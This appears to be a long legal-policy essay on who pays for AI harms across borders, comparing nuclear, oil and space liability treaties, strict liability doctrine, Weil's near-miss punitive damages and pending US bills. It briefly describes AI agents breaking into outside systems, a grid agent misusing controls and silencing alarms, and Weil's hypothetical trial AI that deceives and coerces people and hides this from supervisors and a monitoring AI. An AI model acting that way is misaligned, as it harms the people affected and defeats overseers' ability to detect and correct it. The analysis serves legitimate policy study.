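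The Trail Smelter ruling held Canada responsible for damage caused by a company it neither owned nor directed. The principle could extend to a government that knowingly lets a developer run dangerous tests without safeguards. But the standard of proof is higher than in an ordinary negligence case, and AI failures are harder to trace than smoke from a single smelter.

The Commission developed the duty further in the United Nations' *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). Under these draft articles, a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant cross-border harm or reduce the risk of it. It must require prior authorisation for hazardous activities, have the risks assessed and notify countries that may be affected. Because this is a duty to take care and not a guarantee against harm, Australia would have to show that the United States had failed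 to supervise OpenAI properly in the case of the company's agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal. The articles also cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences, so they might apply to a blackout but are unlikely to apply to a stock-market crash that trading agents set off.

The UN's *Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) cover accidents that occur even though a state has done everything required of it. They recommend that states ensure prompt and adequate compensation by making the operator liable without proof of fault, requiring it to carry insurance and, where appropriate, setting up industry funds. The principles are not a binding treaty, although courts can treat parts of them as evidence of customary law.

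Even a good claim against a state may have no court to hear it. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in general. Individuals who sue a foreign government in their own courts usually face state immunity. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American living in Maryland alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because American law lifts immunity for such wrongs only if the entire wrong takes place in the United States, and Ethiopia had allegedly sent the spyware from abroad. A government that ran a hostile AI agent from its own territory could raise the same defence.

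### Treaties that settle liability in advance

The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) also encourage states to negotiate treaties for particular hazardous activities. States had already done so for space objects, nuclear plants and oil tankers. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2004), known as the Paris Convention, covers mainly western European countries. The IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025) describes the oil conventions, which the Funds help to administer.

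| | Space objects | Nuclear plants (Paris) | Oil tankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable party | Launching state | Plant operator | Registered owner |
| Proof of fault | Not needed for damage on the ground | Not needed | Not needed |
| Limit on liability | None | Set by each country, normally at least €700m | $6m to $119m, depending on the ship's size |
| Compulsory insurance | No | Yes | Yes, for more than 2,000 tonnes of oil cargo |
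| Further money | None | Public funds under a supplementary treaty | International fund, to a total of $270m, or $997m in some countries |
| Where victims claim | Through their government | Courts where the accident happened | Courts where the damage happened |

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 has had one major test. On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada and scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Canada complained in its statement of claim (in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1981) that the Soviet Union gave no warning and was slow to answer questions about the reactor. Canada spent nearly C$14m on the search and clean-up. It claimed C$6,041,174.70, which covered only the operation's extra costs and not, for example,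 the normal pay of personnel. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3m. According to *After the Fall*, the settlement did not expressly acknowledge legal liability.

Canada therefore recovered about half of its claim and a fifth of what it had spent, more than three years after the crash. It had to negotiate with a superpower even though liability was absolute, the harm had one obvious source, and the Soviet Union had admitted that the debris came from its satellite.

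The space treaty makes states liable for private launches as well as their own, so a similar treaty for AI would make the American government pay for harm that OpenAI or Anthropic caused abroad. Governments accepted that rule when they carried out nearly all launches themselves. They would have much less reason to accept it for an industry that private companies dominate.

The nuclear treaty removes several of the obstacles the Lyon family faces. Victims claim against one operator, a single court in the country of the accident hears all the claims, and other member countries must enforce its judgments without reopening the merits. If the operator's insurance falls short of the required minimum, its government must cover the difference. The treaty also settles a question from the storm case by counting all the damage as nuclear when a nuclear accident and another event together cause damage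 that nobody can reasonably separate.

The oil treaties are better suited to an AI system run from abroad, because victims can sue in the country where the damage occurs. Under the nuclear rule, the British company might argue that the accident happened in London and that the family had to sue there. The oil treaties also apply to shipowners from countries that never joined. A tanker from any country must carry proof of insurance to enter a member country's port, and victims can claim directly against the insurer.

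A fund compensates victims if the damage exceeds the shipowner's liability limit, if the owner and its insurer cannot pay, or if the owner is exempt, for example because a saboteur caused the whole spill. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea finance the fund according to how much they receive. It can handle very large numbers of victims. According to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the fund had made payments on nearly 37,000 claims from a 2023 spill in the Philippines by the end of 2025, most of them connected with fishing.

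### Would such a treaty work for AI?

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a January 2026 paper by Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics, draws four ideas from these and other schemes: strict liability, a single liable party, collective compensation funds and international sharing of the largest losses. It also considers the no-fault programme for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines, which paid victims even in countries with weak courts. The paper does not propose a particular institution, and it raises serious doubts about each idea. Compulsory insurance on the scale required for nuclear power could exclude poorer countries, and using public money could leave taxpayers with the losses while companies keep the profits.

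The paper wrongly describes the Paris Convention as rejecting exemptions for armed conflict. Article 9 still frees operators from liability for accidents directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection. An AI treaty that copied Article 9 might leave victims of a wartime cyberattack without compensation.

The harder problem is whether AI resembles the industries these treaties cover. The world has about 440 working power reactors, and IOPC Funds (2017) counted just over 8,000 tankers at sea. Governments can license and inspect them one by one. Training of the most capable models is similarly concentrated in a few companies and large data centres, but their use is not, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can count the copies.

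Reactors and tankers also normally have known owners, and a public authority designates each nuclear operator before any accident. For AI, Tran thinks choosing the liable party may be infeasible in practice. Small companies in poorer countries are a particular concern because they may deploy models whose risks they cannot afford to cover.

A compensation fund can pay victims even when nobody knows who owns the ship that harmed them. In February 2024 the barge *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago and spilled an estimated 4,650 tonnes of oil. It had no insurer, and investigators had not established its true owner by the end of 2025. By then, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds had paid about TT$44m (roughly $6.5m) in compensation. An AI fund could likewise pay victims who could not identify the model that harmed them. But the oil fund requires proof that the pollution came from a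 ship covered by the treaty, and the victim of a cyberattack may be unable to prove that the attacker used AI. An AI fund that did not require such proof would end up insuring against all cyberattacks.

Damage from oil and radiation is also easier to measure. Inspectors can find oil on a beach, and the oil treaties limit compensation for environmental damage, apart from lost profits, to the cost of reasonable restoration. Burst pipes and hospital bills in the storm case would be just as easy to count, but biased decisions and the gradual loss of reliable public information, which Tran includes among cross-border AI harms, would be harder. Existing limits are low even for countable losses. The $997m available for an oil spill in the best-protected countries would cover a third of the $3bn of physical harm.

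A narrower treaty would avoid some of these problems. It could cover only death, injury and property damage from AI systems supplied commercially for critical infrastructure. Countries could require an insurance certificate before letting a foreign system control a grid or hospital, much as ports require one from tankers. Victims could sue at home, and a levy on developers' revenue could finance a fund. Such a treaty would help the family in Lyon, but it would do little about stolen models, published weights or attacks by hostile states.

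It would be difficult to get the main AI powers to join an international compensation fund like the one for oil spills. Many countries that import oil also have coasts to protect, so they benefit from the fund their companies pay into. Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, but the victims could be anywhere, so those two governments might expect their companies to pay far more than their citizens would receive. Even without that obstacle, a treaty can take decades to enter into force. States agreed a treaty on spills of hazardous chemicals and other substances in 1996 and revised it in 2010, and the director of IOPC Funds expects it to enter into force in 2027.

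## Strict liability for AI developers: the rule, the proposals and the objections

The oil and nuclear treaties make companies pay without proof that they were careless. American courts can do the same without a treaty or statute if they decide that an activity is abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI with blasting and with keeping a pet tiger, whose owner must pay if it bites a neighbour, however careful he was. If courts accept the comparison, a developer that took every reasonable precaution could owe the victims in the storm case $3bn, whereas under negligence law it would owe them nothing.

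### From a flooded coal mine to the Restatement

The rule goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. The water broke through old shafts beneath it and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable because he had collected something on his land that was likely to do harm if it escaped, and this was not a natural use of the land.

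American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), a judge decides whether an activity qualifies by weighing six factors, including the size of the risk, whether care can remove it, how common the activity is and how much the community gains from it. The *Restatement (Third)* requires only that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common use. Many states still apply the six factors, so whether a court could count the benefits of AI directly would depend on the state.

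Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they must still prove that the activity caused their losses, and the harm must come from the risk that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. Washington's Supreme Court rejected the farmer's claim because blasting is considered dangerous for its flying rock and shock waves, not for its effect on mink. The Restatement's rule also covers only physical harm, so it would not normally help the businesses that lost $5bn in the storm case.

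### Does frontier AI meet the two conditions?

A federal appeals court applied the first condition narrowly in 1990, after a toxic and flammable chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The court refused to hold the manufacturer that shipped the chemical strictly liable. Careful maintenance of the car would have prevented the leak, so the court thought negligence law was enough.

Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that strict liability suits AI because its creators admit they do not know what it can do. Their ignorance supports the claim that care cannot remove all of the risk, but a claimant would still need evidence that the remaining risk is highly significant, such as a record of serious incidents at careful companies. That risk may also differ between training a model, using it inside the company and releasing it.

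Training a frontier model easily meets the second condition, because only a handful of companies can afford it. But a model that cannot act outside its developer's computers endangers few people unless someone steals it. The danger grows when the developer gives the model tools and network access during training.

A developer's internal use of AI fits strict liability best. The developer keeps the dangerous thing under its own control, as Rylands did, and few companies run hundreds of hacking agents at once. If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI on this ground, OpenAI could have argued that reasonable care would have removed the risk, because a properly sealed test environment would have held the agents. That defence would have come close to admitting negligence. At the same time, the easier the break-in was to prevent, the weaker Hugging Face's claim for strict liability would have been.

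This form of liability is hardest to apply to public release. Ramakrishnan points out that courts generally refuse to impose it on sellers of dangerous items, as opposed to users. Guns are the usual example, since the danger comes from improper use. The first condition also assumes that everyone takes care, including users, so the risk would include serious harm done by an agent whose user behaved sensibly, but not a criminal's misuse of a model.

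A released model may fail the second condition as well, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. The Restatement treats transmitting electricity as a common activity because power lines are everywhere, even though a single company may do it in each area. A developer could make the same argument about its widely used models. Ramakrishnan expects highly dangerous capabilities to spread to more developers. That would make it harder to call such models uncommon, so the doctrine would protect the public less as more companies created the danger.

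A legislature can avoid these difficulties by declaring an activity abnormally dangerous. Whether it should depends largely on economics.

### What strict liability adds to reasonable care

Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. It therefore has no financial reason to reduce the remaining risk or to consider whether the activity is worth continuing. Ramakrishnan illustrates the second point with a lorry driver who takes a much longer route because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury find the choice of route negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would have to pay for every accident he caused, so he would take the longer route only when the view was worth the added risk.

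In the earlier negligence example, the grid agent still had a 0.1% annual chance of causing a $3bn disaster after the developer added a check, or $3m of expected harm a year. Suppose the agent earns $4m a year and $1m of research would find a way to halve the remaining risk. A claimant could not prove that skipping the research was careless, because nobody knew beforehand what it would find.

| Developer's choice | Profit before damages | Expected harm | Profit under negligence | Profit under strict liability |
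|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the agent | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Supply it with the check | $4m | $3m | $4m | $1m |
| Supply it with the check and do the research | $3m | $1.5m | $3m | $1.5m |

The developer pays for the research under strict liability but not under negligence. If the agent earned only $2m a year before the research, the developer would still supply the agent under negligence. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $0.5m a year even after the research, so it would withdraw the agent or charge more. The example assumes the developer can pay $3bn.

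In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil concludes that negligence cannot deal with dangerous behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because a court could not identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that the court can find the release itself careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and he thinks such a defence would invite punitive damages.

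His reply shows that negligence can cover some decisions about whether to carry on an activity. The gap in the table remains, because releasing the agent with the check may be reasonable.

### Weil's proposal: charging for the disaster that nearly happened

Ordinary strict liability works only for harms that a company can pay for. When the damages exceed what a developer can pay, it is judgment-proof. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability then gives the developer even less reason to take care than negligence does, because taking care cannot reduce what it owes. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, accepts that damages after a catastrophe would be impossible to collect. He proposes collecting them earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe.

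Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants very ill. The system's deployers could not have been confident that its faults would be exposed by such limited harm. A similar system's faults might have stayed hidden until it could do far more damage.

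There are 100 participants, and each has suffered $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10m. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1tn on average. Weil values that risk at its expected cost and divides it among the participants:

0.2% × $1tn = $2bn

$2bn / 100 = $20m each

Each participant would receive $20.1m, and the company would pay $2.01bn in total. The extra money is meant to make the company account for the risk before it deploys the system, so the windfall to the participants is a side effect. A legislature could send most of the extra money to a public fund, as some American states do with part of ordinary punitive damages.

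The $2bn award matches the risk only if such a deployment is certain to cause a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. If the chance were 10%, a company deciding whether to deploy the system would expect to pay 10% × $2bn = $200m for a risk worth $2bn. To offset this, the court would have to award $20bn, which could bankrupt many developers.

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with the amount rising as their models gained dangerous capabilities. Developers could deploy a model only if they found an insurer or raised enough money to insure themselves. Insurers would charge for the risk from the first day, before any lawsuit. This part of the plan depends on insurers offering far more cover than they do now.

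### The legal barriers, and the missing number

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which most victims of an AI accident could not prove. Weil argues that state courts, state legislatures and Congress all have the power to drop this requirement.

The Constitution is a harder obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would satisfy due process. Weil's award is 200 times the ordinary damages. An award of nine times the ordinary damages would give the participants a total of $90m in punitive damages, less than 5% of the $2bn. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, which would exclude nearly everyone Weil's catastrophe would have hurt.

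Weil notes that some precedents allow punitive damages many times larger than the loss. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10m in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm had it succeeded. A statute that published the formula in advance would also address the complaint that companies have no fair warning of such awards, although it could not override the Constitution.

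The ratio matters less after a larger accident. If a jury in the storm case found that deploying the grid agent had carried the same 0.2% chance of a $1tn catastrophe, the $2bn punitive award would be two thirds of the $3bn in ordinary damages. The constitutional limit therefore weakens Weil's plan most in small accidents, which give society a warning with the least harm.

A court would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, assumed above to be 0.2%. If the claimants' expert put it at 2% and the company's expert at 0.02%, the award would be $20bn on the first estimate and $200m on the second. Weil concedes that this is a formidable problem, but replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on some estimate of how large the risk is. Jurors would make their estimate after seeing how a particular system had failed, while a regulator has to decide beforehand.

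He is right that nobody can avoid estimating, but a damages award needs a much more precise estimate than a rule does. A regulator could forbid grid agents to silence alarms if the rule was worth its cost whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.02% or 2%. A jury has to choose one number, just after hearing how people were hurt, when a catastrophe may seem more likely than it was.

### Benefits that the developer does not receive

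Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability can suppress benefits that the developer is not paid for. Suppose that, in the version of the example where the agent earned $2m a year, it also prevented $4m a year of ordinary outages, and the households that benefited paid nothing extra. With the research, society would gain $1m + $4m − $1.5m = $3.5m a year. The developer would still lose $0.5m a year, so strict liability could drive a useful product off the market.

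An English judge gave the traditional answer in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a traction engine set fire to a haystack. He said that if the profits from a dangerous machine do not cover the damage it causes, the public is better off without it. Ramakrishnan replies that this does not always hold in real markets, and that liability has probably driven some highly beneficial vaccines off the market.

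Weil would use subsidies to make up for the missing benefits. A grant of $1m a year would keep the grid agent in use while its developer still paid for accidents. Ramakrishnan objects that a general grant would not change a developer's smaller decisions. His example is a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever a user harms himself with the answer, it will train the model to refuse too often, however large its grant. Only a subsidy tied to useful answers would help, and no official could design one for every use of a general-purpose model.

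This objection is strong for advice and everyday software, but much weaker for a few extreme dangers. Hardly anyone outside a specialised laboratory benefits when a model can design a new pathogen. Some supporters would therefore limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which capabilities qualify. The ability to attack a power grid without human help presumably would, but he asks how courts would classify the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, which defenders also need. Legislators could avoid the question by basing strict liability on the size of the harm, but developers would then not know whether it applied until the harm had occurred.

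### Catastrophes without a warning

Weil's plan fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. He acknowledges that developers would then take too much risk, because they would never expect to pay the punitive damages, but he sees no strong reason to think the catastrophe will come first. The incidents of 2026 support him to some extent, since agents from more than one company broke into outside systems without causing a disaster. They are weaker evidence about biological misuse, where an attacker's failed attempts might go unnoticed until one succeeded.

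A near miss can lead to punitive damages only if a victim sues. Hugging Face's chief executive decided not to sue OpenAI, so the best-documented incident of the year produced no award for Hugging Face. The prospect of huge punitive damages would encourage other victims to sue, but it would equally encourage companies to settle with them quietly.

Companies might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, a developer could train its models to behave well in clinical trials, where victims sue, and do nothing about their willingness to deceive. Weil accepts in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that liability could give companies strong reasons to eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings. He would base punitive damages largely on how much the precautions that prevent such accidents also reduce the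 risk of catastrophe. The award should be high if precautions that halve the number of accidents of a certain kind would also halve the chance of catastrophe, and low if they would leave that chance unchanged. This is sensible, but the jury would also have to estimate how strongly the two risks are related.

### Would developers hide more or less?

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested in 2024 that strict liability might make companies less reluctant to investigate certain risks, since a company that must pay anyway has less to lose from a record of its own carelessness. Ramakrishnan, a co-author, has since become more doubtful. Evidence of bad conduct would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Evidence that a model can cause a certain kind of harm would become more costly to the company, because the victim would mainly have to prove causation.

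Weil's punitive damages would worsen this problem. A company whose internal memo put the chance of a $1tn catastrophe at 0.2% could be ordered to pay $2bn. If the company had never made the estimate, the claimants would have to find their own expert to make one. Regulators or insurers could require the estimate, but outsiders would then have to make sure the developer did the work honestly.

Negligence suits also expose what companies did. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. Some scholars fear that claimants would stop looking for such facts if strict liability let them win without them. Ramakrishnan thinks many would keep looking, because proof of serious wrongdoing raises the award.

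### Liability first or regulation first?

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should supplement regulation, but that lawmakers who had to choose between them should probably choose regulation. One of their reasons is that tort law is slow. A claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most claims settle before a judge can clarify the law. Weil answers that legislatures could write the rules in advance, because companies change their behaviour when they expect to pay damages. That is convincing as long as companies also expect the legislature to keep the rules after intense lobbying.

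They also worry about which developers would take the most risk. Under liability, each developer decides how careful to be using its own estimate of the danger, so the boldest may simply be the one that underestimates the danger most. Weil's compulsory insurance would add an insurer's more cautious estimate. Regulation would address the problem more directly by requiring the same precautions from every developer, whatever its own estimate.

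Weil's best argument against relying on regulation is that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. An agency can require companies to follow established safety practices, but it cannot easily make them discover better ones. Strict liability rewards a developer for any discovery that reduces accidents, including one that no official has thought of. The argument is weaker when the possible loss exceeds what the developer owns.

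Besides harms for which nobody has a valid claim, such as election interference, Weil himself lists other problems that liability cannot solve. A company may be unable to protect its models from a foreign intelligence service, even if it would have to pay for the consequences. Publishing a model may also help foreign rivals catch up and push other companies into taking more risks, but no court would hold the publisher liable for an accident at one of those companies. He would address such problems with direct regulation, subsidies and international agreements. Both sides therefore want to combine liability with other policies, and disagree mainly about which to rely on most.

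### What the bills would change

The fullest strict-liability text is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks. The institute published it alongside a milder alternative, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026). In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. Hawley's later AI Agent Accountability Act deals with hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would instead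 protect developers from claims.

| Text | Whom it covers | Harm | Standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm | Strict liability | Model bill, July 2026 |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Frontier developers as manufacturers, with joint liability along the supply chain | Harm from defective models | Product defect | Model bill, July 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers of AI systems | Harm from AI products | Product liability, including failure to take reasonable care | Introduced in the US Senate, September 2025 |
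| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking | Missing safeguards for developers, recklessness for operators | Announced 1 October 2026, pending on 9 November |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Frontier developers | Critical harms | No liability without intent or recklessness, if the developer publishes certain documents | Introduced February 2026 |

The ARCH Act would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so courts would not have to apply the Restatement's two conditions. It would cover developers that have used more than about 10^26 computational operations in a training run. Harm is catastrophic if it involves at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1bn in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage can accumulate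 over 12 months to reach these thresholds. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims should not have to prove fault because they cannot see design and safety decisions made inside a few laboratories.

The storm case would qualify, because the agent disrupted a power grid. Victims could recover from the developer without showing that the model was defective. The integrator and the utility would be exempt under the act, but victims could still sue them for negligence. The act lets a developer seek contribution from other frontier developers, but not from a utility that granted unsafe permissions. It also cancels any contract in which the utility promised to cover the developer's liability. The act does not clearly state whether victims could recover purely financial losses.

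For published models, a developer would be strictly liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. The two sides would therefore still argue about foreseeability, a dispute that strict liability was partly meant to avoid.

A larger weakness is that the ARCH Act does nothing about near misses. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no deaths, and Weil's clinical trial would fall far below every threshold. The act imposes strict liability only when losses are already enormous, and it does not require developers to carry insurance. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring companies to carry insurance for losses larger than they could pay themselves. Such a requirement would make the act far more useful to victims.

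Neither federal bill goes as far. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), a hostile account in a libertarian magazine, quotes the AI LEAD Act as making developers liable when a "failure to exercise reasonable care" is a proximate cause of harm. That part of the bill sets an ordinary negligence standard but uses the language of product liability. It would mainly settle whether AI systems count as products.

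The AI Agent Accountability Act would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking in the United States. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This is stricter than the plan Hawley outlined in September, when he spoke of companies that design their agents recklessly (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). Under the bill, a developer with reasonable safeguards would still not be liable. The bill would probably not apply to the storm case, because the agent misused controls the utility had given it and did not break into anything.

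State legislatures have considered stronger rules. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, proposed making developers strictly liable to people other than the user for some AI conduct that would be a tort if a human did it. Vermont's *H.792* (2026), as introduced, counts a company as a developer even if it builds an AI system only for internal use. Such a definition could cover dangerous models that are never released.

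### Protecting developers that follow the rules

Illinois bill SB 3444 covers disasters of about the same size as the ARCH Act does, but would limit developers' liability instead. Its critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and at least $1bn in property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for these harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. It could also qualify for this protection by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

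If the storm case counted as a critical harm, a developer that was merely careless could avoid the victims' $3bn claim. The victims could then claim only from the integrator and the utility, which had $0.6bn between them in the earlier example. According to the official synopsis, a developer must publish the documents to be protected, which is a light requirement for avoiding claims of that size. Supporters can reply that the protection gives developers a reason to adopt safety rules that no law requires.

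Certification could make such protection from liability harder to get. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, who could then have used certification as a defense against some claims for injury and property damage. But certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient, unless the state withdrew its approval from those whose certified developers caused accidents.

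Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary even of liability shields that developers must earn by meeting a required standard. Once a company had met the standard, it would have less reason to do more, and safety practice could stall at the level the legislature chose. They firmly reject an unconditional shield like Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

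Congress could also override the states. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, supported the idea, arguing that conflicting state liability rules would slow innovation and burden small developers most. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that a moratorium could remove the first forms of accountability without replacing them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Frazier's concern remains reasonable, since under these proposals a careless developer could owe billions for a blackout in one state and nothing for the same blackout in Illinois.
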